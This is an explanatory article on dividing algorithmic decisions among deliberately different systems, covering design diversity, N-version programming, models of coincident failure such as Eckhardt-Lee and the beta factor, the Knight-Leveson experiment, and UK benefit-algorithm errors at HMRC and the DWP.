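# Dividing algorithmic decisions among independent, deliberately different systems

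## What does it mean to divide a decision among deliberately different systems?

An organisation divides a decision among deliberately different systems when it gives the decision to several systems that differ in design, data, objective or operator, and has them decide together or check one another. It does this to limit the harm that one faulty algorithm can do. Engineers have built flight controls and railway signalling on this principle for decades. More recently, computer scientists, legal scholars and philosophers have raised the related concern that many institutions may come to rely on the same algorithm in hiring, lending and public administration.

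A public agency might decide housing benefit claims with a single algorithm that counts wages by calendar month. Someone paid every four weeks gets thirteen payments a year, so two of them fall in the same month. The algorithm then records a doubled income and stops the benefit. If nobody at the agency has noticed this error, every claimant with two paydays in that month loses the benefit at the same time and for the same wrong reason. A hundred caseworkers would also make mistakes, but these would be scattered across cases, and some caseworkers would realise that the second payslip came from the four-week pay cycle.

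Something close to this happened in Britain in 2025. After a pilot in 2024, HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the tax authority that also pays Child Benefit, used Home Office travel data to look for families who had left the country. According to the National Audit Office's *HMRC’s use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026), HMRC opened 23,794 enquiries in the first full rollout, then paused to deal with emerging problems. The travel records included flights that families had booked but never taken. HMRC had wrongly suspended payments to about 13,700 of some 23,800 families, according to The Detail's *‘Disastrous’ anti-fraud scheme that wrongly cut child benefits to resume*.

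The Department for Work and Pensions justified profiling all housing benefit claimants by citing a pilot in which two out of three "high risk" cases were receiving the wrong amount, according to Big Brother Watch's *DWP algorithm mistakenly flags 200,000 people for possible fraud and error* (2024). In real use, about two-thirds of the flagged claims were legitimate, The Guardian reported in *DWP algorithm wrongly flags 200,000 people for possible fraud and error* (2024). The algorithm only chose which claims to review, so the harm in these accounts is intrusive reviews and about £4.4 million spent on needless checks, which is much milder than a stopped payment.

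### The reasoning

The proposal assumes that the agency's algorithm will contain faults that testing has missed. Powell, Arlat and colleagues call this approach fault acceptance in *Tolerance of Design Faults*. When failure would have extreme consequences, designers assume that faults remain and build the overall system to keep working despite them. Software faults are also systematic. The same inputs produce the same wrong answer every time, so running the program again does not help.

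The agency could add a second system, built by other people in a different way. This system will also have faults, possibly more than the first. But if its faults lie elsewhere, it will compute the right award on many of the claims that the first system gets wrong, and the two outputs will differ. If each claim has one right answer, a difference means that at least one system is wrong, and the agency learns this before it sends the letter. With three systems, it may be able to use the majority result. Undetected harm is then limited to claims that the systems get wrong together.

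Dividing a decision this way doesn't require anyone to know in advance what the fault is, which is most of the appeal. In *Review of Software Design Diversity*, Bishop (1995) calls diversity a protection against uncertainty and observes that designers use more of it as the uncertainty grows or the consequences get worse.

The argument depends heavily on the systems failing independently, which means that one system's failure on a case doesn't change the probability that another fails on it. This is a demanding statistical condition. Two teams can work in different cities without communicating and still write programs that don't meet it. Engineers call it a coincident failure when two or more systems are wrong on the same case. A common-cause failure is a coincident failure that comes from something the systems share, such as a specification, a dataset or a supplier.

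The form of the output also affects which errors a comparison can detect. If the systems only answer "grant" or "refuse", two that are both wrong necessarily give the same answer, so comparing them won't expose the error. But two different mistakes in calculating an amount in pounds will usually produce different figures.

### Copies are not enough

Redundancy means having more than one system for the same job, whether or not the systems differ. Design diversity means making them differ on purpose so that they do not share the same faults. Suppose the agency runs three copies of its program in three data centres and takes a majority vote. If one site loses power, the other two copies keep working. But all three copies give the same wrong answer for the claimant with two paydays, so the vote does not correct the error.

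The standard example is the first flight of the Ariane 5 rocket in June 1996, which the Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traces step by step. The rocket carried two units for measuring its position and movement, one active and one on standby, with identical hardware and software. The software came almost unchanged from Ariane 4. Ariane 5 built up horizontal speed faster, and in a calculation that served no purpose after lift-off, one value grew too large to convert to a 16-bit integer. The standby unit shut down, and the active unit shut down for the same reason within one 72-millisecond data cycle. The main computer then treated the active unit's diagnostic output as flight data and swung the nozzles to their limits. The rocket broke up about 40 seconds after the start of the flight sequence.

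The Board blamed a habit of guarding only against random hardware failures, for which a spare unit is a sensible remedy. *CyberInsecurity* (Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues, 2003) similarly argues that replication in computer networks protects cheaply against random faults but does little against an attack that works on every copy.

A second unit with differently written software might not have saved the rocket. The project partners had agreed to leave the Ariane 5 trajectory out of the unit's requirements, and the specification required a shutdown after any software exception. A second team working faithfully from that document could have made the same assumption about speed and included the same shutdown.

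### The layers on which systems can differ

A decision system here means an algorithm together with the data, objective, suppliers and organisation that produce its decisions. Two systems can differ in any of these parts and be identical in the rest, so it matters which parts differ.

| Layer | How the agency's second system could differ | What can go wrong in both if they share the layer |
|---|---|---|
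| Specification | It averages income over a year instead of taking each calendar month | Both stop benefit for people with two paydays in a month |
| Training data | It learns from decisions that survived an appeal, not from all past decisions | Both reproduce the mistakes of earlier caseworkers |
| Objective | It penalises wrongful refusals more heavily than overpayments | Both save money at the expense of the same claimants |
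| Method | It applies written rules, where the first uses a learned model | Both handle the same unusual households badly |
| Model supplier | It uses another developer's model | One flawed model or update reaches both |
| Hardware | It runs on other processors at another site | One breakdown stops both |
| Operating institution | An independent tribunal service runs it | One official can have both altered |

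The HMRC case belongs in or near the second row because the problem was in the records the system used, whether or not the system learned anything from them. A second program using the same travel records would probably have flagged many of the same families, however different its code was.

An experiment in computer security shows that even a narrow difference between systems can be useful. In *Building Diverse Computer Systems*, Forrest, Somayaji and Ackley (1997) altered a compiler, the tool that turns source code into a runnable program, so that it added between 8 and 64 random bytes to larger blocks of working memory. Each copy of a program then had its own memory layout, which stopped an attack that relied on the exact layout of a Linux printing program. The technique takes little work because nobody has to write a second program, but the copies are designed to behave identically for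 the ordinary user. Applied to the agency's algorithm, it would stop some intruders but would not fix the payday fault.

### Three arrangements

In a joint decision, several systems work on the same case, and an adjudicator, which may be a rule, a program or a person, turns their outputs into one decision. For example, the agency might have three systems each compute an award, then pay the amount that at least two of them produce. When the systems are learned models, practitioners call the combination an ensemble, and the adjudicator often takes an average instead of a vote. Every case passes through the adjudicator, so a flaw in it can affect any decision. Powell and colleagues list precision problems in the voting component among the primary causes of failure. For instance, the outputs of two correct programs can fail to match because the programs round differently.

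A check is a lighter arrangement in which one system decides and another tests the result, and the tester need not repeat the whole job. In a recovery block, a program's output has to pass an acceptance test, and if it fails, an alternative program runs. In a self-checking pair, the second program may do the calculation less accurately, or work backwards from the answer. Each flight control computer on the Airbus A320 contains such a pair, with a control lane that drives the outputs and a monitor lane that runs a differently designed program. If their results diverge, the computer isolates its own output and another computer takes over. The housing agency could catch the payday fault with a much cruder check. It could hold back any letter that stops an award when the claimant's earnings over the past year have barely changed.

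Separate institutions can also each make their own decisions without an adjudicator, as employers and lenders already do. Suppose that a council hardship fund and a housing charity also help people with rent. A tenant whom the agency wrongly refuses can still get help there, unless all three use the same algorithm. Monoculture means that many institutions decide with the same algorithm, and polyculture means that they use different ones. Critics of monoculture most fear systemic exclusion, in which every institution in a sector rejects the same person.

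The appropriate arrangement depends on the kind of failure it is meant to limit. Joint decisions and checks mainly protect against error. They limit bias only if the systems do not share it, and systems that have all learned from the same past decisions probably do. Separate institutions allow a person refused because of bias to apply elsewhere, but they do not correct the refusal.

Identical copies of a system protect well enough against outages caused by a power cut, and design diversity helps only when the cause is a software fault or a bad update. Comparing outputs can even make outages more frequent, because a pair that halts whenever its outputs differ will halt more often than a single system. When a pair halts on an aircraft, other computers can take over, but cases will pile up at an agency that has only two systems and no spare caseworkers.

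Manipulation gets harder when an attacker has to defeat several designs at once. Birman and Schneider write in *Security Risks from a Software Monoculture*, a report on a workshop for the US Air Force, that when machines are identical, a single attacker can do considerable damage for a relatively small investment. Separate institutions offer weaker protection, because a fraudster can try each in turn and needs to fool only one.

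Dividing a decision can also protect against abuse by the operator, but only if different institutions run the systems. If a minister orders a stricter threshold to reduce awards before an election, a vote among three systems in the same ministry does not prevent this, because the order applies to all three.

### Where the idea comes from

The idea of comparing dissimilar calculations dates to the nineteenth century, when Dionysius Lardner wrote about Charles Babbage's mechanical computers. Electronic engineers began with identical copies. The Czechoslovak computer SAPO, which Antonín Svoboda built in 1951, used triplication and voting to catch memory errors. Triplication suits hardware because components tend to break at random, so one relay can stick while its two copies keep working.

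Software does not wear out, and copying a program copies its mistakes, so in the 1970s several researchers turned to programs that differed. Liming Chen and Algirdas Avizienis introduced N-version programming in 1977. Groups that do not interact write several programs from one specification, the programs run in parallel, and a decision procedure compares their outputs at points set by the specification. Their central conjecture was that independent programming would greatly reduce the chance of identical faults in two or more versions.

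The argument for diversity in computer security began with analogies to biology. Forrest and colleagues compared uniform computers to an ecosystem dominated by a few species. Geer and colleagues, writing when Microsoft Windows ran on nearly all personal computers, used the example of farmers who plant more than one crop so that one blight cannot destroy everything. Two years later, in *monoculture on the back of the envelope*, Geer conceded that there had been no rush to diversify. He thought an organisation had only two options, to embrace monoculture because identical machines allow it to manage risk consistently, or to abandon monoculture in order to survive.

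Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, showed mathematically that when decision-makers converge on one algorithm, the overall quality of their decisions can fall, even if that algorithm is more accurate for each of them alone. This can happen even without an unexpected shock, such as the blight that threatens a single crop. Institutions still have ordinary reasons to converge. *Algorithmic Pluralism* (2023) points out that few can afford to build their own systems.

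### Two doubts

Systems built to be different may still fail in the same way. Programmers may make mistakes on the same hard cases, and any team could overlook the four-weekly payday. In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the assumption that separately written programs fail independently, and their results contradicted it. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, in *Modelling software design diversity*, still find clear evidence that diversity gives some gain in reliability over a single version, but no comparable agreement beyond that. How much protection a second system adds therefore has to be measured.

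The other doubt concerns the people whose claims are decided. If the agency sends half its claims to one system and half to another, two neighbours with identical circumstances can get different answers, and neither system's rules will explain why. This reduces coherence, which means that decisions across systems are consistent with one another and can be explained as one policy. A joint decision avoids this problem because every claim goes through the same combination, though the result may be harder to explain. Separate institutions are meant to differ, but the benefit of that is disputed too. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, argue that with a fixed number of jobs and candidates, the same number of people go without work whether or not employers share an algorithm. The number of housing benefit awards isn't fixed, so a second institution that decides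 differently can add an award, rightly or wrongly, without taking one from somebody else.

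## How much protection does a second or third system add?

If two systems fail independently and each gets one claim in 100 wrong, both will be wrong on only one claim in 10,000. In practice, almost anyone who builds such a system finds the same claims harder, so the systems' errors cluster on those claims and the second system helps much less. Researchers worked out the mathematics of this in the 1980s.

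### If failures were independent

Suppose the agency runs two systems, each with probability p of getting a randomly chosen claim wrong, and sends every disagreement to a caseworker who always finds the right answer. The agency then issues a wrong decision only when both systems are wrong. If they fail independently, the probability of this is p².

Engineers call this a 1-out-of-2 arrangement because one working system is enough. Littlewood and colleagues illustrate it with a nuclear plant in which either of two channels can shut down the reactor, whatever the other does. Shutting down the reactor is the safe choice, but a housing agency has no equally safe default, so it needs the caseworker.

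With three systems and a majority vote, the decision is wrong when at least two systems are wrong. The probability that a particular pair is wrong while the remaining system is right is p²(1 − p), and there are three such pairs. The probability that all three are wrong is p³. Adding these gives

3p²(1 − p) + p³ = 3p² − 2p³.

When p is 0.01, this comes to 0.000298, or about three wrong decisions in 10,000. The vote lets through almost three times as many errors as the pair does, because any two of the three systems can outvote the one that is right. Bishop makes the same comparison for programs that contain a fault and also finds that the pair does better by up to a factor of three. The benefit of the third system is that the agency can reach a decision without a caseworker.

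Multiplying probabilities like this is attractive because testing alone takes so long. Littlewood and colleagues calculate that a system must handle about 4,600 test cases without a failure to give 99% confidence that it fails at most once in 1,000 cases. Showing a rate of one in a million the same way takes about 4.6 million cases. If failures were independent, two systems that had each passed the shorter test would seem to fail together at most once in a million cases.

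### Why separate development does not make failures independent

*A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) showed why the multiplication is wrong. Eckhardt and Lee imagined a population of programmers who could each write a program to the same specification. The difficulty function, θ(x), is the proportion of these programmers whose program would fail on input x. If four in ten programmers would overlook the four-weekly payday, θ is 0.4 for a claim that depends on it.

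This model treats commissioning a system as drawing one program at random from the population, and commissioning systems from two separate teams as two independent draws. On any given claim, the two systems therefore fail independently, and both fail with probability θ(x)². Such independence is about the most that separate development could achieve.

But the agency doesn't know which claim will arrive next, so it has to average θ(x)² over all claims, weighted by how often each kind comes in. The variance of any quantity is the average of its square minus the square of its average. Rearranging this gives Eckhardt and Lee's result, in which E stands for the average over claims:

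P(both wrong) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ).

The average difficulty E[θ] equals p, so the first term is the p² that independence predicts. The variance is positive unless every claim is equally difficult. Two systems that different people develop separately in the same way will therefore, on average, fail together with probability greater than p².

Eckhardt and Lee illustrate this with coins. Two similar coins each land tails with probability 0.4 under one set of conditions and 0.6 under another. If the two sets of conditions are equally likely, each coin lands tails half the time. But both land tails with probability 0.5 × 0.4² + 0.5 × 0.6² = 0.26, which is more than the 0.25 expected if the coins were independent. When one coin lands tails, that is evidence that the conditions favour tails, so the other coin is more likely to land tails too. Similarly, one system's error is evidence that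 the claim is hard, so the other system is more likely to err on it too.

The effect is much larger when claims vary more in difficulty. Suppose 2% of housing claims are hard, perhaps because of irregular pay, and each system has a 0.4 probability of getting a hard claim wrong and a 0.002 probability of getting any other claim wrong.

- One system errs with probability 0.02 × 0.4 + 0.98 × 0.002 = 0.00996, or 0.996%.
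- Two systems err together with probability 0.02 × 0.4² + 0.98 × 0.002² = 0.00320, or 0.320%.
- Independence would predict 0.00996² = 0.000099, or 0.0099%.

Both systems are wrong on about 320 of 100,000 claims, nearly all of them hard claims. If their failures were independent, the agency could expect 10. Bishop calls the ratio between these figures, about 32, the dependency factor. The second system is still useful, since it exposes about two-thirds of the first system's 996 errors.

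Eckhardt and Lee emphasise that a low error rate doesn't make failures independent. Independence depends on how much the error rate varies from case to case. Littlewood and colleagues give an example with only five possible inputs, in which a single program fails on 0.58% of demands and a pair fails together on 0.37%. Assuming independence would understate the joint failure rate by a factor of about 110.

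A case can also be difficult for reasons other than what programmers find hard. Bishop describes error masking, in which the rest of a calculation hides a program's internal mistake. For example, if a claimant's savings are over the limit, the agency's systems will refuse the claim even if they get the claimant's income wrong. Mistakes about income only show up when the claimant passes the savings test, so those claims expose income errors in both systems at once, even if the errors are unrelated.

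### When a vote makes matters worse

On a claim with difficulty θ, a majority vote among three separately developed systems is wrong with probability 3θ² − 2θ³. This is 0.352 for the hard claims and 0.000012 for the others, so the overall error rate is 0.02 × 0.352 + 0.98 × 0.000012 = 0.00705, or 0.705%. If the systems' errors were independent, the rate would be 0.030%. Overall, the vote removes less than a third of the agency's errors. It removes almost all the errors on ordinary claims, but only reduces the error rate on hard claims from 40% to 35.2%.

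On some claims the vote is worse than a single system. The difference between the two error rates is

θ − (3θ² − 2θ³) = θ(1 − θ)(1 − 2θ),

which is negative when θ is more than one half. If nine teams in ten would overlook the four-weekly payday, a single system gets the claim wrong 90% of the time and the vote gets it wrong 97.2% of the time. The occasional system that handles the payday correctly usually loses the vote.

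The same threshold appears in the jury theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* explains, the theorem applies to a group that chooses between two options, such as guilty or innocent, by majority vote. It assumes that each member is more likely to be right than wrong, and that members are right or wrong independently of one another. Under these conditions, a larger group (with an odd number of members) is more likely to be right, and the probability approaches certainty as the group grows. A majority of 101 jurors is right about 98% of the time if each juror is right 60% of the time, but only about 2% of the time if each is right 40% of the time.

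Condorcet's theorem requires both competence and independence, and Dietrich and Spiekermann argue in *Jury Theorems* (2016) that these two assumptions are in fundamental tension. The housing systems show one form of this tension. On a particular claim, separately developed systems may well err independently, but if the claim is hard enough, they are not competent. Averaged over all claims, each system is right 99% of the time, but their errors are not independent.

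Adding more systems can eventually raise the error rate. If each system errs on the hard 2% of claims with probability 0.6 instead of 0.4, one system is wrong on 1.40% of all claims and a vote of three on 1.30%. With five systems the error rate rises to 1.37%, and with seven to 1.42%, which is worse than using one. As the number of systems grows, the error rate approaches 2%, because the majority gets almost every hard claim wrong.

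Eckhardt and Lee found the same pattern in their own examples, although they thought such extreme difficulty was perhaps highly unlikely. They proved that voting reduces the average error rate if no input is one that more than half of the programmers get wrong. But the gain can still be disappointing. In the case they considered more realistic, a single program fails on two inputs in 10,000, and no more than a tenth of the programmers get any given input wrong. Getting the failure rate below one in a billion then takes 17 programs, whereas five would be enough if the programs failed independently.

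### Systems developed by different methods

Eckhardt and Lee's model draws all the systems from one population, so the same claims are hard for all of them. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended it to systems that teams develop by different methods. The agency might have one team write out the benefit rules as a program and another train a model on decisions that survived an appeal. Each method, A or B, has its own difficulty function, and the probability that both systems are wrong becomes

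E[θA × θB] = E[θA] × E[θB] + Cov(θA, θB).

The first term is again the prediction from independence. The variance has become a covariance, which is positive if claims that are hard for one method tend to be hard for the other, and negative if they tend to be easy for the other. When it is negative, the two systems fail together less often than if they were independent.

Suppose the second system also errs on 40% of its hard claims, which again make up 2% of all claims but don't overlap with the first system's. The probability that both systems are wrong is then 2 × (0.02 × 0.4 × 0.002) + 0.96 × 0.002² = 0.000036, or 0.0036%. This is lower than the 0.0099% expected if their errors were independent. For a vote among three systems, each with its own hard claims, the error rate is about 0.011%. The table gives the results for 100,000 claims.

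| Wrong decisions per 100,000 claims | If failures were independent | Same hard claims | Different hard claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| One system | 996 | 996 | 996 |
| Two systems, both wrong | 10 | 320 | 4 |
| Vote among three | 30 | 705 | 11 |

A small overlap removes much of this benefit. If the two systems share one in fifty of their hard claims, the covariance is zero and the pair does only as well as independence predicts. If they share a tenth, coincident failures rise to 0.035%, and if they share half, to 0.162%. That last rate is about half of what the agency gets with no diversity of method, but still 16 times the rate independence predicts.

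Littlewood and colleagues doubt that the possibility of negative covariance has much practical use, because they see no way to justify assuming it in a real application. Some mechanisms can produce it, though. Bishop describes faults in two reactor-protection programs that affected similar functions. When one program failed, it always produced a 1 where the answer was 0, and the other always produced a 0 where the answer was 1, so the two could never be wrong on the same input. An agency would get the same protection from one system that errs only by refusing claims and another that errs only by granting them.

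Different methods can benefit a pair even when the covariance is not negative. The square of θA − θB is never negative, so θA × θB is on average no larger than the average of θA² and θB². A mixed pair therefore fails together no more often than the two unmixed pairs do on average. Littlewood (1996) concludes in *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures* that if designers know two methods differ but have no reason to prefer a pair from one over a pair from the other, they should take one system from each.

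When one method is clearly worse, the designers have to weigh its extra errors against the benefit of having a system that fails differently. A much less accurate second system can still be the better choice. Suppose the agency could add a crude program that errs on 5% of claims, spread evenly over hard and ordinary ones. Its error rate is five times that of the main system, but both would be wrong on only 0.050% of claims, compared with 0.320% for two good systems that find the same claims hard. Caseworkers would have more work, because the systems would disagree on about 5.9% of claims instead of 1.4%.

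This reasoning does not apply to majority votes among three systems. For example, people paid every four weeks, students and people with lodgers might each make 1% of claims, with no overlap between the groups. System A always gets the first two groups wrong, system B the first and third, and system C the second and third. Each system is wrong on 2% of claims, and they are never all wrong on the same claim. But two of the three are wrong on every claim from these groups, so the vote is wrong on 3%. If all three systems failed on the same two groups instead, the vote would be wrong on only 2%. Littlewood and colleagues warn that such cases exist, and Littlewood and Miller found no simple rule for the best mix in a two-out-of-three vote that did not depend on conditions nobody can verify in practice.

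### The beta factor

Reliability engineers usually deal with shared failures in a simpler way. The beta-factor model, which K. N. Fleming introduced in 1975, divides a component's failures into those that affect it alone and those that have a common cause and affect every component at once. The beta factor, β, is the proportion with a common cause. Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, describe it as perhaps the most commonly used approach across industries. They give the formulas for equipment that fails over time. For two systems that decide one claim, the probability that both fail is approximately

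((1 − β) × p)² + β × p.

With the agency's error rate of 0.00996 and a β of 0.1, the rate of coincident failure is 0.000080 + 0.000996, or about 0.108%. The second term, for common causes, makes up more than nine-tenths of the total. If both teams halved their error rates and β stayed the same, coincident failures would only about halve, whereas they would fall by three-quarters if failures were independent.

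Engineers use widely varying values for β. Littlewood cites hardware data in which β lies between 0.07 and 0.4. For a two-out-of-three system that must fail no more than once in 1,000 demands, he says each component could fail on 1.8% of demands if failures were independent, but on only about 0.5% with a realistic allowance for common causes. IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, uses a checklist of 37 questions to set β. The results range from 0.5% to 5% for signal-processing units and from 1% to 10% for sensors and the devices that carry out the action. Rausand and Lundteigen list criticisms of the checklist, including that its scores seem a bit arbitrary and are not explained. Any of these values would be hard to defend for a housing-benefit algorithm.

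The model also assumes that a common cause disables every component, so its common-cause term is the same for a pair and for a vote among three. But exactly two of the agency's three systems are wrong on 28.8% of hard claims, and all three are wrong on only 6.4%. The model leaves out the hard claims on which exactly two are wrong, so it underestimates the vote's errors. A β of about 0.32 reproduces the 0.320% of claims on which both systems in a pair err, but in the formula for a vote, the same β predicts errors on 0.33% of claims, less than half the true 0.705%.

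Littlewood also questions whether β stays constant as systems improve. Suppose both teams fix every error on ordinary claims and none on the hard ones. Each system's error rate falls from 0.996% to 0.8%, but the two are still wrong together on 0.320% of claims, so β rises from about 0.32 to 0.40. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* models this trade-off, in which debugging makes each program more reliable but may make the programs less diverse.

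### Assumptions that a working agency breaks

All the figures for pairs hold only if a caseworker resolves every disagreement correctly. With the same hard claims, the agency's two systems disagree on about 1,350 claims in 100,000. If the caseworker gets a tenth of these wrong, wrong decisions rise from 320 to about 455. If the caseworker picks one of the two answers at random, the total is 996, the same as with one system, so the second system's entire benefit depends on how well disagreements are resolved.

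The models also treat the teams as independent draws from a population, but real teams are not independent. Littlewood and colleagues point out that teams can influence each other without speaking. If one team finds a fault in the shared specification, for instance, the project managers send the correction to every team. Systems that rely on the same faulty records are linked more closely still, because even for a given claim, the failure of one is evidence that the other has failed too. Such systems can fail together more often than even Eckhardt and Lee's formula predicts.

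Eckhardt and Lee also assume that inputs arrive independently and that the mix doesn't change over time. But benefit claims come in waves. In a month when many claimants have two paydays, the share of hard claims might rise from 2% to 10%. Both systems would then be wrong together on 1.6% of that month's claims, five times the usual rate, and a yearly average wouldn't show the increase.

Every formula here also depends on each claim having a right answer. The amount a claimant earned in March has one, but it is less clear that there is one when the agency has to decide whether two people who share a flat are living as a couple, since careful officials could disagree. On claims like that, a majority shows only that most of the systems agree.

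The difficulty function describes an average over all the systems that could have been built, so the particular pair the agency bought may do much better or much worse than that average. The agency also cannot work out the function for itself, because that would take many separately developed systems. Researchers have measured coincident failures by commissioning dozens of versions of small programs, but no agency will do this for a benefits system.

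The agency can test its actual systems on different kinds of claim. Littlewood and colleagues suggest multiplying the two systems' error rates within each kind, weighting the results by how common each kind is, and adding them up. They expect that in most cases failures within each kind will be independent or positively related. If so, the true rate of coincident failure is at least this high, and a regulator could refuse to accept any lower figure. For the two systems that have difficulty with the same claims, the method gives 0.320% if the agency tests the hard claims as a separate group, but only 0.0099% if it tests all claims together.

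## Do independently written programs fail independently?

Eckhardt and Lee's model predicts that separately written programs will fail together more often than independent ones would. The size of the difference depends on the problem and the programmers, and only an experiment can measure it. Knight and Leveson's 1986 paper, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, reported the first experiment designed to test independence. Other groups had already written programs in parallel, but two of those groups had assumed that an output was correct whenever both programs produced it, so they could not have noticed when both made the same mistake.

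### Twenty-seven programs from one specification

Nine students at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a Pascal program from the same specification, which originally came from an aerospace company and described part of an anti-missile system. The program receives up to 100 points from a radar, checks fifteen conditions, such as whether certain points fit inside a circle of a given radius, and decides whether to launch an interceptor. It also produces 240 intermediate yes-or-no results. Knight and Leveson counted a failure if the decision or any intermediate result was wrong, or if the program crashed.

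Knight and Leveson told the students not to discuss the work among themselves and answered their questions by email. Each program had to pass an acceptance test of 200 random cases. The cases were different for each program, because a common test might have removed the same faults from all of them. They then ran the 27 programs on one million random cases and compared the results with those of a reference program already tested on several million cases. They estimated that this corresponded to about twenty years of use, because each case represented an unusual radar event that might occur every ten minutes.

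The individual programs were very good. Six never failed, and 23 of the 27 were right on more than 99.9% of cases. The worst failed on 9,656 cases, or just under 1%. Yet at least two programs failed together on 1,255 cases.

| Programs that failed on the same case | Number of cases |
|---|---|
| 2 | 551 |
| 3 | 343 |
| 4 | 242 |
| 5 | 73 |
| 6 | 32 |
| 7 | 12 |
| 8 | 2 |

Independent failures would have produced about 126 such cases on average. (A recount in Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* gives 127.) The observed number is about 100 standard deviations higher (z = 100.51), and a z of 2.33 would have been enough to reject independence at the 99% confidence level. Chance is an even less plausible explanation for three or more programs failing together. Given the programs' individual failure rates, independence predicts less than one such case in the million, but there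 were 704.

In a preliminary analysis, Knight and Leveson found that every shared fault involved programs from both universities, which suggests that the faults did not come only from habits students had learned from the same lecturers. One Virginia program failed on 323 cases, and one Irvine program failed on all of them.

### The mistakes they shared

The 27 programs contained 45 faults, and about half of these involved two or more programs. For example, the specification required programs to compare angles, but four programmers compared their cosines instead. With exact arithmetic this gives the same answer. But near 0 and 180 degrees the cosine barely changes with the angle, so two different angles can have the same cosine after rounding. The mistake caused 71 to 206 failures in each of the four programs, but it made more than one of them fail on the same case only eight times.

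Another mistake was in checking whether three points lie on a straight line. A programmer can do this by measuring the angle at one of the points, which is 180 degrees if that point lies between the other two and 0 degrees if it lies at one end. More than one programmer remembered only one of these possibilities. This caused 231 failures in one program and 37 in another. The counts differed because the rest of the programs' calculations differed. Both programs failed on all 37 of those cases.

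Knight and Leveson did not blame the specification for these mistakes. Researchers had found ambiguities in it during an earlier experiment, and Knight and Leveson corrected them before giving it to their students. Nothing in it suggested comparing cosines. They attributed the cosine mistake to a poor understanding of how computers round numbers, and the other to a gap in the programmers' knowledge of geometry.

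They offered two explanations for why the programs shared so many faults. Some parts of a problem may simply be harder, and the students gave surprisingly similar answers when asked which parts they found hardest. Alternatively, compilers and testing may catch the slips that only one person makes and leave the misunderstandings that many people have. That would help explain why debugging can make programs less diverse.

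### The dispute over the result

Algirdas Avizienis, one of the inventors of N-version programming, and several of his former students rejected the experiment. Knight and Leveson answered them point by point in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

Some of the dispute was about what proponents of N-version programming had claimed. Avizienis had conjectured that separate programming would make similar errors improbable, without saying how improbable. Knight and Leveson tested statistical independence, a much stronger claim, because some practitioners were assuming it when they calculated reliability. Their result rules out independence for the programs they tested, but they never claimed that N-version programming does not work. Two programs can fail together ten times as often as they would if their failures were independent, and still do so rarely.

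The critics also argued that a more rigorous development process would have removed most of the faults. They described the programming as casual and the 200 acceptance cases as too few. Knight and Leveson replied that the students had tested their programs before the acceptance test, which served only to admit programs to the experiment. The students' programs failed on an average of 0.07% of cases, compared with 27% in an earlier experiment by one of the critics, John Kelly, although Kelly may have chosen difficult inputs. This is a good answer to the charge of poor quality, but it doesn't settle whether better testing would have reduced the correlation. Knight and Leveson acknowledged that nobody had run a controlled comparison. Their closest evidence was Timothy Shimeall and Leveson's study of eight programs, in which extensive testing was unlikely to find the faults that caused coincident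 failures.

Avizienis and Michael Lyu pointed to their own later project, in which programmers wrote six versions of a program in six languages. Of the 82 faults removed before acceptance, only one pair was identical. Knight and Leveson objected that counting identical faults does not test independence, because programs can fail together through faults that look unrelated. They also argued that the project had left little room for diversity. Its specification was 64 pages long, compared with six for their own experiment, and it prescribed algorithms and intermediate values so that the programs could be compared during the calculation. Anyone who builds such a system faces this difficulty, because the teams have to share more of the design when the adjudicator compares more steps.

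Mark Joseph objected to how Knight and Leveson counted failures in a vote. They counted a vote as failed if most of the programs were wrong, even if the wrong outputs differed, whereas Joseph thought it failed only if similar errors produced a wrong result. Knight and Leveson answered that a system that delivers no result has also failed, since otherwise a program that always aborted would count as perfectly reliable. That argument is convincing for an aircraft in flight but less so for a housing agency, where three different amounts would send the claim to a caseworker instead of producing a wrong letter. The distinction made no difference for the 1986 programs, whose results stayed the same when the votes were recounted separately for each of the 241 outputs.

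The critics also could not attribute the result to the use of students, because all the university experiments had used them. One Irvine participant with more than ten years of professional experience wrote a program whose failures coincided with those of a program by a Virginia student who had no professional experience.

### A larger experiment

NASA's Langley Research Center led another experiment with a more elaborate process. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* (Eckhardt, Caglayan and colleagues, 1991) tested twenty versions of an aerospace program that sixty programmers from four universities had developed and certified. *Development of N-version software samples for an experiment in software fault tolerance* reports that each version came from a team of two. Knight and Kelly both took part, and Knight and Leveson describe the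 development method as closely related to the one their critics favoured. The versions still did not fail independently on 921,000 test cases.

*Experiments in fault tolerant software reliability*, which describes an experiment with twenty programs, gives the critics some support. Only seven of the 61 distinct faults were similar across programs, although such faults spanned as many as 14 programs. Most of the seven were trivial, and proper testing would easily have found them. The two difficult ones both came from ambiguities in the specification, which Knight and Leveson had ruled out as a cause in their own programs. Careful testing and a clear specification can therefore remove some shared faults, but the 1986 programs show that a clear specification alone is not enough.

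### Can voting pay without independence?

In 1997, Les Hatton argued that buyers should care less about independence and more about what they get for their money. *N-version design Versus one Good Version* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2000) restates his argument that three programs of ordinary quality and a vote may be more reliable than one excellent program that costs as much to develop. The three programs are more reliable if voting reduces failures by a larger factor than spending the same money on a single program would.

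Littlewood and colleagues calculated how much voting reduced failures in the 1986 data. On average, a single program failed on 698 cases in a million and a two-out-of-three vote failed on 37, a 19-fold reduction. If the programs had failed independently, the vote would have failed on only about one case in a million, a reduction of more than 600-fold. The vote therefore lost most of its theoretical benefit but still removed about 95% of failures.

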